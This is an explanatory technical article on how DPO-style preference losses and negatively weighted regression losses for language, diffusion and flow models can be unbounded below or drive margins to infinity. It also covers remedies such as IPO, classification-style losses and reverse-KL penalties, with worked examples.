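# Unbounded losses in DPO-style training, and what contrastive and negative-sample losses do about them

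## What is a DPO-style loss, and what does it mean for a loss to be bounded below?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a generative model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, two outputs, and a label showing which output somebody preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method for language models as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. Researchers have since applied it to image generators, and many later training methods have the same basic form.

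All of these methods train a model by lowering a number called the loss. Normally a lower loss means a better model. But a loss that also rewards making some outputs less likely may have no lower limit, so it can keep falling while the model gets worse. Whether this happens depends on the exact form of the loss, so it helps to see where that form comes from.

### From preference pairs to a loss

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

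$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}).$$

Such products can be tiny. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so in practice people work with the logarithm, which here is about −69. The logarithm of a probability is at most zero but has no lower bound, which causes much of the trouble with training a model to make responses less likely.

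*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a preference pair in which the prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a delayed assignment. The preferred response suggests a polite apology with an explanation and a new deadline, while the rejected one says to tell the professor you were busy. The preferred response (the "winner") is denoted $y_w$ and the rejected one (the "loser") $y_l$.

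The older way of using such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Engineers first fit a reward model, which gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, and then train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from it. It is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of the log-ratio $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, and it is zero only when the two models agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, training could push the model toward responses on which the reward model is no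 longer accurate, or make it collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

DPO starts from the fact that this problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the model's responses, so the objective is a single average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define

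$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With this substitution the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. In words, the best model is the reference model with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$.

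Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best model gives the better response a probability of 0.73 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.99995 when $\beta = 0.1$.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the formula can be turned around to express the reward through the model:

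$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In the two-response example with $\beta = 1$, the log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62 and $\log Z$ is 0.62. Adding $\log Z$ to each log-ratio gives back the rewards 1 and 0. Rafailov and colleagues call the first term, $\beta$ times the log-ratio, the implicit reward. Any language model defines an implicit reward relative to a reference model.

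What remains is to connect rewards to human choices. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which gives the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the reward gap between two responses into the probability that one is preferred over the other. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 5 gives just over 99%. The probability depends only on the gap, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same for both responses to a prompt.

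Putting the trained model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and asking which parameters $\theta$ make the recorded preferences most probable, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)\right].$$

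The margin is the expression in the inner bracket, the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. The scaled margin is the margin multiplied by $\beta$. This loss doesn't require training a reward model or sampling from the model during training.

Using log-ratios as rewards loses no generality in principle. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function has an equivalent of this form, differing from it only by a term that depends on the prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. The Bradley–Terry model is the stronger assumption. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that differences of scores must sum to zero around any three responses. Preferences that run in a circle break this rule, as do some that have a consistent order, and using a bigger model does not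 fix this.

A training step pushes $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ up and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ down, with the same weight on both, $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{scaled margin})$. When training begins, the model equals its reference, so the margin is zero, the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and the weight is $\beta/2$. At a scaled margin of 5, the weight has fallen to 0.7% of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original experiments, a scaled margin of 5 is a margin of 50, which means the odds of $y_w$ over $y_l$ are about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times what they are under the reference model.

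Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without the weight, which maximised the preferred response's log-probability and minimised the rejected one's, and they report that it can make a language model degenerate.

### Images: squared error in place of likelihood

A diffusion model generates images by learning to undo noise. Training takes an image $x_0$, draws random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the two into $x_s = a_s x_0 + b_s \epsilon$, where the level $s$ sets the amount of noise. The network takes the mixture, the level, and optionally a text prompt as input, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared distance between the prediction and $\epsilon$. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, classically over about 1,000 steps.

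Flow-matching models predict a velocity instead of the noise. In the common straight-line version, a point travels from a noise sample to an image, so its velocity is the image minus the noise. The network takes a point along the way and predicts that velocity, again trained with squared error. To generate an image, the model follows the predicted velocities from noise to image. When one end of the path is Gaussian noise, the two approaches are essentially equivalent, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) mostly treats them as one.

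Neither kind of network can predict its target perfectly, because many combinations of image and noise produce the same mixture. Its best prediction is the average of the targets consistent with that mixture. Ordinary training therefore moves predictions toward that average, and overshooting it increases the loss.

DPO needs the log-probability of an output, which takes a lot of computation to get from a diffusion model. In a step-by-step model, the probability of an image is an integral over every denoising path that could have produced it. The continuous version requires solving a differential equation and tracking how the flow stretches or squeezes space along the way. Squared error can be used instead. Lai and colleagues show that the negative log-likelihood of an image is at most a sum of terms whose trainable part is mostly a weighted total of squared prediction errors. The errors are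 squared because the steps are Gaussian. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is proportional to the squared distance between their means, and here that distance reduces to the error in the predicted noise.

So a small error guarantees a reasonably high likelihood. But raising the error on a rejected image only raises the upper bound on its negative log-likelihood, which doesn't guarantee that the image has become less likely. Practitioners also tend to drop the weights from the sum, which further weakens the link between error and likelihood.

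Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds on this substitution. The derivation assigns the reward to a whole denoising path and splits the path's probability into single steps. An inequality for convex functions (Jensen's) then allows training to look at one randomly chosen step at a time, and for Gaussian steps the log-ratio turns into a difference of squared errors. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) writes the resulting loss for one pair as

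$$-\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, T\, \omega_s\, \Delta\big), \qquad \Delta = \big(e_\theta^w - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w\big) - \big(e_\theta^l - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l\big),$$

where $e$ is the squared prediction error of the trained or the reference model on the preferred ($w$) or rejected ($l$) image, $T$ is the number of steps and $\omega_s$ is a weight for the noise level. A negative $\Delta$ means that the trained model has improved more on the preferred image than on the rejected one. It can get there by predicting the preferred image better or, as *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) stresses, by predicting the rejected image worse.

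Lai and colleagues end their derivation with a simplified surrogate that leaves out the logistic function and minimises a weighted $\Delta$ directly. Near the start of training, the surrogate pushes the model in much the same direction as the original loss. But it has no lower bound, because the rejected image's error enters $\Delta$ with a minus sign and has no upper limit.

### Bounded below, attained minimum, saturation

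A loss is bounded below if it never goes below some fixed number, whatever the model's parameters. It has an attained minimum if it reaches its lowest value at finite parameters. A loss can be bounded below without having an attained minimum. Three functions of a single variable $t$ show the possibilities. In a preference loss, $t$ corresponds to the scaled margin.

| Loss | Lowest value | Slope at t = 0 | Slope at t = 5 |
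|---|---|---|---|
| −t | none | −1 | −1 |
| log(1 + exp(−t)) | approaches 0, never reaches it | −0.5 | −0.0067 |
| (t − 1)² | 0, at t = 1 | −2 | +8 |

The loss $-t$ is unbounded below. Its slope is the same everywhere, so training pushes as hard on a pair that is already far apart as on one it has not yet separated. Up to a constant factor, this is the DPO loss with its weight removed. Zeng and colleagues note that a linear loss also makes the objective unbounded in a related method, which trains a reward model to score human demonstrations above the model's own responses. The usual remedy is to pass the score difference through a log-sigmoid.

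That remedy produces $\log(1+\exp(-t))$, which equals $-\log \sigma(t)$, the DPO loss for one pair. This loss is always positive, so it is bounded below by zero. It also saturates, which means a pair's gradient weight shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. But it never reaches a minimum, because every increase in $t$ still lowers it. The squared loss $(t-1)^2$ reaches its minimum at $t = 1$. Beyond that point its slope is positive, so training pulls $t$ back.

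A bounded loss can therefore still drive its argument to infinity, because saturation only slows the growth. Suppose gradient descent with very small steps acts directly on $t$, starting from zero, with time measured so that the loss $-t$ takes 5 units to reach $t = 5$. The logistic loss takes about 152 units to reach $t = 5$ and about 22,000 to reach $t = 10$. After that, $t$ keeps growing without limit, roughly like the logarithm of training time. Under the loss $(t-1)^2$, $t$ settles at 1 almost at once. Real networks are more complicated because all the pairs share the same parameters, and because an optimiser like RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which can cancel part of the slowdown.

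Whether a loss is bounded below also depends on the values its input can take. Ordinary language-model training minimises $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which has the same form as $-t$ but cannot fall below zero, because the logarithm of a probability cannot rise above zero. Reversing the sign to make a bad response less likely gives $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which has no lower bound because it falls towards $-\infty$ as the probability approaches zero. Similarly, squared error is never negative, but with a negative weight it can fall without limit.

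Even the logistic loss can have its minimum at a finite $t$ if labelers disagree. If a fraction $\eta$ of them prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest at $t = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, which is about 1.1 for a 75–25 split. Wills and colleagues state the general result, including that the best $t$ is infinite when the preference is certain. In a dataset with one label per pair, every preference appears certain, so no finite margin minimizes the loss for a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately.

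## Is DPO's own loss unbounded below?

No, because the logistic function keeps the loss above zero. But when all the labels on a pair agree, every increase in the scaled margin $t$ still lowers the loss a little, so training can push the margin towards infinity.

### What happens without the logistic function

Without the logistic function, DPO's loss would be $-t$, which is unbounded below. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) considered and rejected this linear version in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. Their method, SPIN, fine-tunes a language model in rounds, without preference labels. In each round, the new model learns to distinguish human-written responses from those of the previous round's model. The simplest way to do this is to find a score function $f$ that maximizes the average of $f(x,y) - f(x,y')$, where $y$ is the human response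 and $y'$ is the previous model's. This amounts to a linear loss on the score difference.

Chen and colleagues say that this objective is unbounded and that continued training drives the score of the opponent's responses to minus infinity. They chose the logistic loss because it is non-negative and smooth, and because its exponentially decaying tail helps keep the scores from growing too large.

Only the score of the opponent's response can diverge, because probabilities cannot exceed one. SPIN's score, like DPO's implicit reward, is a multiple of the log-ratio between the new model and the old one. If the old model gives a human response a log-probability of −69, that response's log-ratio can never exceed 69, whereas the log-probability of the opponent's response can fall without limit. Any loss that pushes the margin to infinity, including DPO's, must therefore push the probability of the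 rejected response to zero.

The table compares the two losses for $\beta = 0.1$. The log-ratio gap is the margin before multiplying by $\beta$, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The gradient weight is the size of the loss's slope with respect to $t$.

| Scaled margin | Log-ratio gap (nats) | Linear loss | Logistic loss | Weight, linear | Weight, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.5 |
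| 2 | 20 | −2 | 0.127 | 1 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 50 | −5 | 0.0067 | 1 | 0.0067 |

Such gaps mean enormous changes in the odds, but in a long response the change is spread over many tokens. If a 100-token rejected response accounts for the whole of a 50-nat gap, each of its tokens has become about 39% less likely on average.

Raising the scaled margin from 5 to 10 lowers the linear loss by another 5. The logistic loss can fall by less than 0.007 from its value at 5, even if the margin goes to infinity. This matters when a model trains on many pairs at once. Under the linear loss, training can offset a badly ranked pair at $t = -5$ by pushing another, already well-separated pair from 5 to 10. Under the logistic loss, the badly ranked pair adds about 5 to the total, and separating the other pair further can offset less than 0.007 of that.

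Now suppose that annotators prefer the first response only 80% of the time. The average linear loss is $-0.8t + 0.2t = -0.6t$, which still falls forever. The average logistic loss is

$$0.8\log(1+e^{-t}) + 0.2\log(1+e^{t}),$$

and it has a lowest point at $t = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, the log-odds of the preference, as the general result of Wills and colleagues implies. With $\beta = 0.1$ that is a gap of 13.9 nats. The loss there is 0.50, and by $t = 5$ it has doubled to 1.01.

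### When all the labels agree

Preference datasets rarely record such disagreement. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% in a small sample. If each pair has only one label, it favours the less popular response a fifth of the time. Even with three labels per pair, all three favour the more popular response about half the time.

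When one response is always preferred to another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite reward gap. The optimal model under the KL penalty then gives the rejected response zero probability. Raising $\beta$ does not help, because the exponent in the optimal model is the reward divided by $\beta$, and an infinite gap divided by any finite $\beta$ is still infinite. Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more one-sided.

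Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model has the same problem in principle. Azar and colleagues argue that underfitting partly protects it in practice, because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite and the KL penalty working. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a toy problem with three possible responses and no prompt. The data contained one comparison of each pair, the comparisons gave a consistent ranking, and the reference model was uniform. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the top response at every value of the KL coefficient they tried. In another test, one response never won a comparison, and DPO pushed its probability to zero. They expect this second case to be much more common in real data, since most responses appear in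 very few comparisons and many never win one.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, describe what else can be true of a model that minimizes the loss. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. For any positive $\beta$, every pair then has an infinite margin at every global minimum. These minima are limits that training can approach but never reach. At each one, every rejected response has a probability of zero. The preferred responses only need probabilities above zero, however small, and the remaining probability can go to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

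Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C. Annotators preferred A to B and never saw C, which is gibberish. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta = 0.1$. A model with probabilities of 0.98 for A and 0.01 each for B and C has a DPO loss of 0.49. A model with probabilities of $10^{-6}$ for A and $10^{-50}$ for B almost always produces C, but its loss is 0.00004, which makes it far better by the training objective.

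Fisch and colleagues say that $\beta$ can slow convergence to such a solution but cannot change where training ends up. They also think their assumptions are more realistic than they look, because real datasets have one or a few labels per pair and language models have billions of parameters. That seems right about the infinite margins. But the theorem only shows which end points have the lowest possible loss, and a model that puts all its probability on A is one of them. Which one a real network approaches depends on how its responses share parameters, and preferred responses do sometimes become less likely during DPO training.

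Since very large margins barely improve the loss, a small extra penalty can rule them out. Fisch and colleagues suggest adding $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which reverses the order of the two models in the usual penalty. This term grows without limit as $\pi$'s probability for any response the reference model could produce goes to zero, so the degenerate solutions no longer minimize the total loss.

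### Losses that stop at a finite margin

Another option is to replace the logistic function with one that attains its minimum. Azar and colleagues find one by writing DPO's objective in terms of preference probabilities. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO maximises the average log-odds of being preferred, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit. Moving a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 1.4 to the log-odds, while moving it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3, so a tiny gain on a nearly certain preference can add more to the average than a large gain on an uncertain one.

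Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed one. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same reason for considering IPO: DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can dominate the KL term. On a dataset of labelled pairs, IPO's loss comes down to

$$\left(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the margin. Training pulls the margin towards $1/(2\beta)$ from both sides. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5 nats. If annotators disagree 80–20 on a pair, the average of the squared losses is lowest at 3 nats. DPO's optimum would be at 13.9 nats with the 80–20 split, and at infinity with unanimous labels.

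With IPO, $\beta$ also controls how close the model stays to the reference, as intended. Suppose there are two responses, the reference model gives them equal probability, and one is always preferred. IPO's best model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.993 when $\beta = 0.1$, 0.62 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.51 when $\beta = 10$. DPO's best model gives it a probability of 1 in all three cases.

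However, a finite margin doesn't determine the individual probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO keeps the ratio between the two responses close to the reference model's ratio but doesn't keep each probability close to its reference value. Azar and colleagues themselves give an example in which the data never include one of three responses, and IPO's loss has infinitely many minima. In the example with the gibberish response C, a model that produces C 99% of the time has an IPO loss of zero as long as A is 148 times as likely as B. So IPO removes the infinite margin, but in this case its loss still doesn't distinguish a useful model from a useless one.

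DPO and IPO belong to a larger family of losses. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observe that learning from pairs is a form of binary classification, so most classification losses can serve as preference losses when applied to the scaled margin. Three of the six losses they list already had a counterpart in preference training.

| Loss | Formula | Existing method | Effect on a large margin |
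|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−t)) | DPO | Pushes it up, ever more weakly |
| Exponential | exp(−t) | – | Pushes it up, ever more weakly |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(t))² | – | Pushes it up, ever more weakly |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − t) | SLiC | None beyond t = 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − t)² | – | None beyond t = 1 |
| Squared | (t − 1)² | IPO | Pulls it back to t = 1 |

(Tang and colleagues put IPO's target at a scaled margin of 1, where Azar and colleagues have one half. The two versions are the same up to a factor of two in $\beta$.)

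All six losses are bounded below by zero, but only the last three reach it at a finite margin. On Azar and colleagues' three-response problem, the first three kept raising the probability of the winning response, while the last three held the model closer to the reference.

Near the start of training the losses are more alike. For small margins, Tang and colleagues approximate any smooth loss $f$ in the family by

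$$\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\rho)] \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2].$$

The middle term pushes the margin up, since $f'(0)$ is negative. The last term holds the margin near zero, which keeps the model near its reference. The ratio $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$ sets the strength of the last term relative to the middle one. It is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the logistic loss, so at the same $\beta$ DPO starts out with half the restraint of IPO. The linear loss $-t$ has a second derivative of zero, so it has no restraining term even at the start.

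Tang and colleagues trained models to summarise text with each of the six losses, for 20,000 steps and at many values of $\beta$, and scored the results with a separate preference model of 11 billion parameters. As a model's KL divergence from its starting point grew, its summaries first got better and then got worse. The curves were much the same for all the losses, with similar peaks at a similar KL divergence. However, the squared and truncated quadratic losses did best with a $\beta$ of around 1, and most of the others with a $\beta$ of around 10. With the logistic loss and a $\beta$ of 0.01, the model easily drifted far enough to do badly.

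So in training runs of this length, choosing a suitable $\beta$ mattered more than choosing a loss that attains its minimum. Tang and colleagues note that real preferences are almost never fully one-sided, which keeps losses like DPO's reasonably well behaved. When each pair has only one label, this presumably depends on the network treating similar pairs alike, so that conflicting labels on different pairs partly cancel.

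### Does DPO still solve the problem it came from?

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO as another way to reach the model that maximises reward under a KL penalty. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if that optimal model gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one.

This is a condition on raw probabilities, whereas the margin measures change relative to the reference model. Write $\delta$ for $\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$ and $\Delta r$ for the true reward gap. The formula for the optimal model gives

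$$\delta_{\text{optimal}} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than $\Delta r/\beta$, the optimal model favours it too. For an 80% preference, $\Delta r = \ln 4$, so with $\beta = 0.1$, $\Delta r/\beta$ is 13.9 nats. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 20 nats, the optimal model still favours it by 6.1 nats, which makes it about 460 times as likely as the preferred one. Reward maximisation stops there because going further would increase the KL penalty by more than it increases the reward.

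According to Yang and colleagues, DPO's loss instead keeps falling as $\delta$ rises past the optimum of the original problem towards infinity. On the way, the model passes through a region where the loss has improved but the rejected response is still the more likely one. Training may get stuck there because the gradient weight shrinks as $\delta$ rises. In the example, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12 by the time the two responses are equally likely. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 47 nats, the weight at that point is about 0.009.

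The theorem is less convincing than the description of the failure. To show that the two methods differ when the condition fails, Yang and colleagues take the optimal model, raise $\delta$ slightly on the offending pair, and show that the DPO loss falls. But it falls only if all the labels on the pair agree, and in that case it falls for any pair, including those that satisfy the condition. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, a fifth of them in the example favour the other response, and the DPO loss is lowest at the optimal model, 6.1 nats on the wrong side. Azar and colleagues had already proved that DPO and reward maximisation have the same optima whenever the Bradley–Terry reward loss has a finite minimiser, whether or not the reference model ranks the pairs correctly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution in DPO's derivation holds regardless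 of their condition. The two methods therefore differ because of one-sided labels, which also make the margin infinite.

Their measurements are still a useful warning about reference models. On a standard preference dataset, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and $\beta = 0.1$, they found that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition. The average reward correction $\Delta r/\beta$ was only 0.20 nats, while $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of 47 nats. A correction of 0.20 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.02. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that gap would mean people preferred the "winner" only 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores were probably not on that scale. The 45.5% is best read as roughly the share of pairs in which the reference model gave the rejected response the higher probability.

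Yang and colleagues also deliberately weakened the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. They then trained it on the remaining pairs with DPO or their own variant, which subtracts an extra margin inside the logistic function so that the model has to separate the two responses further before a pair's gradient fades. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another model judges the answers, DPO's length-adjusted win rate was 15–17% and the variant's was 24–28%. With the ordinary reference model and a different judge, the rates were much closer, at 25.1% for DPO and 26.6% for the variant. The extra margin seems to help most when the reference model is bad.

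A loss with a finite target can do worse than DPO when the reference model ranks a pair wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than IPO's target margin, an IPO loss of zero guarantees that the trained model also ranks the pair wrongly. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that favours the rejected response by 20 nats, IPO shifts the margin by 5 nats and stops, leaving the rejected response 15 nats ahead. DPO with one-sided labels would keep shifting the margin, if only weakly, until the preferred response was more likely.

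## Why does a regression loss with negative weights have no minimum?

Diffusion and flow models learn by minimizing squared error, and the simplest way to discourage a bad sample is to give its error a negative weight, which is called signed regression. Suppose a flow model generates a batch of images, a reward model scores them, and training weights each image's squared error by its advantage, which is its reward minus the batch average. Training then fits the above-average images as usual, but it increases the error on below-average images because their weights are negative.

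*Elite-Weighted Supervised Fine-tuning for Goal-Directed Molecular Optimization* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning molecule generators, argues that a regression loss with negative weights has no lower bound. If one sample has a negative weight and its error can grow without limit, raising that error while the other terms stay finite lowers the total loss without limit. In the paper's experiments, the training loss fell below zero and kept falling.

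The argument assumes that the model can raise one sample's error without changing the others. It isn't obvious that a flow model can do this, because several images can produce the same noisy input and the network has to produce a single output for all of them. *SIFR* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens at each input.

### Two targets at one input

Take a single noisy input and let the prediction $v$ be one number. Two images could have produced this input. One has target 1 and weight +1, and the other has target −1 and weight −2. The loss is

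$$(v-1)^2 - 2(v+1)^2 = -v^2 - 6v - 1.$$

This parabola opens downwards, with a maximum of 8 at $v = -3$ and no minimum. Gradient descent from $v = 0$ first moves towards the good target at 1, then passes it and keeps going. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from −3 by 1.2, so after 50 steps $v$ is about 27,000. This is worse than the linear loss $-t$, because the slope grows with the error instead of staying constant.

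If the negative weight is −0.5 instead, the loss is $0.5v^2 - 3v + 0.5$, which has a minimum at $v = 3$. A negative weight therefore doesn't always remove the minimum. But the best prediction now lies outside the range of the two targets, whereas positive weights always give an average between them.

| Weight on target −1 | Loss | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.5v² − v + 1.5 | minimum at 0.33 |
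| −0.5 | 0.5v² − 3v + 0.5 | minimum at 3 |
| −0.9 | 0.1v² − 3.8v + 0.1 | minimum at 19 |
| −1 | −4v | none |
| −1.1 | −0.1v² − 4.2v − 0.1 | maximum at −21 |
| −2 | −v² − 6v − 1 | maximum at −3 |

As the negative weight approaches the positive weight in magnitude, the minimum moves toward infinity. Once the negative weight is slightly larger, the turning point is a maximum, far away in the opposite direction.

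### The general result

Write $z$ for a noisy input, including its noise level, $u$ for the target velocity and $w$ for the weight. Define two averages over all the image–noise pairs that could have produced $z$:

$$m(z) = \mathbb{E}[w \mid z], \qquad n(z) = \mathbb{E}[w\,u \mid z].$$

Expanding the square and then completing it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\|v-u\|^2 \mid z\big] = m\|v\|^2 - 2\,n \cdot v + \text{const} = m\left\|v - \frac{n}{m}\right\|^2 + \text{const}.$$

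The two constants differ, but neither depends on $v$, so whether the loss has a minimum depends on the sign of $m$, the average weight at that input. If $m$ is positive, the loss has a unique minimum at $v = n/m$. If $m$ is negative, the same point is a maximum and the loss is unbounded below.

The full loss averages over all inputs. If $m$ is positive at some inputs and negative at others, the velocity field $n/m$ is a saddle point, because changing the predictions where $m$ is positive raises the loss and changing them where $m$ is negative lowers it. If we change only the predictions where $m$ is negative, the loss goes to minus infinity as the change grows.

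At inputs where $m$ is exactly zero, the quadratic term vanishes and the loss is linear in $v$, so it has no minimum unless $n$ is also zero. Near such inputs, a network would have to learn a velocity $n/m$ that usually grows without bound as $m$ approaches zero and reverses direction when $m$ changes sign.

When the weights are advantages, $m$ must be negative for some inputs unless it is zero everywhere. At any noise level, the average of $m$ over all inputs equals the average weight, which is zero because advantages average zero by construction.

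Even when the average weight is positive, the loss has no minimum for a sufficiently flexible model, because inputs with little noise can be traced to the image they came from. Consider a toy flow model with two equally common images, each a single number: 1, with weight +1, and −1, with weight −0.5. Let $s$ be the fraction of the way from noise to image, so that $z = (1-s)\cdot\text{noise} + s\cdot\text{image}$. At $s = 0$ the input is pure noise and doesn't depend on the image, so $m$ is the average weight, 0.25. At $s = 0.5$ and $z = -0.5$, the input has an 88% chance of having come from the image at −1, and $m$ is −0.32. Near the end of the path to that image, $m$ is close to −0.5.

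The molecule paper's short argument therefore also applies to flow models that are flexible enough. A model that had to predict the same velocity everywhere would still have a minimum here, because only the average weight would matter. Real networks fall between these extremes, but they can usually distinguish a nearly clean bad image from a nearly clean good one.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GeMPO*, arrive at the same ratio $n/m$ while training diffusion models to choose actions, such as those of simulated robots. They point out that where $m$ is positive, a negatively weighted sample contributes its velocity in reverse, which pushes the generated path away from that sample. They also prove that the signed target has at least as high an expected reward as the old model, but the proof doesn't show that minimising the signed loss reaches that target. In practice, they truncate the negative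 weights to avoid destabilising training.

### How this enters DPO for diffusion models

Diffusion-DPO replaces the margin with a difference of squared errors. As before, let $\Delta$ be the change in squared error relative to the reference model on the preferred image, minus the same change on the rejected image. The loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(-K\Delta)$, where the factor $K$ combines all the constants.

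Lai and colleagues' "practical surrogate" drops the log-sigmoid and minimises a weighted average of $\Delta$. The reference model's errors stay constant during training, so the surrogate is a signed regression with weight +1 on preferred images and −1 on rejected ones. Like advantages, these weights average to zero, so the result above applies.

*Diffusion-SDPO* notes that the logistic function doesn't change the direction of the update for a single pair. But in a batch, it weights each pair's gradient differently. It also determines whether the updates eventually shrink.

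*Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same form of loss covers flow matching, and writes out the gradient. Each step lowers the prediction loss on the preferred image by ordinary regression and raises it on the rejected image by gradient ascent, with both gradients multiplied by $K\sigma(K\Delta)$. At $K = 2{,}500$, which the paper gives as a typical value, this weight falls from half of $K$ at $\Delta = 0$ to 0.7% of $K$ at $\Delta = -0.002$.

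| | Bare difference of errors | Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for one pair | Δ | −log σ(−KΔ) |
| Lower bound | none | 0, never reached |
| Push on the rejected prediction as its error e grows | grows like √e | shrinks like √e · exp(−Ke) |

The last row assumes that the error on the preferred image stays fixed. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the distance from the target, so minimizing the bare difference pushes the prediction away from the rejected image's target more strongly as that distance grows. In Diffusion-DPO, an exponential decay in the gradient outweighs this growth, but the rejected image's error still has no upper bound.

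Despite its name, Linear-DPO does not use the bare difference. Li and colleagues replace the sigmoid weight with a straight line clipped between 1 and a small positive constant, because they think fine visual detail needs long, steady training. But since the weight never falls to zero, a loss with this gradient and a fixed reference model would again be unbounded below. (Their reference model moves during training.)

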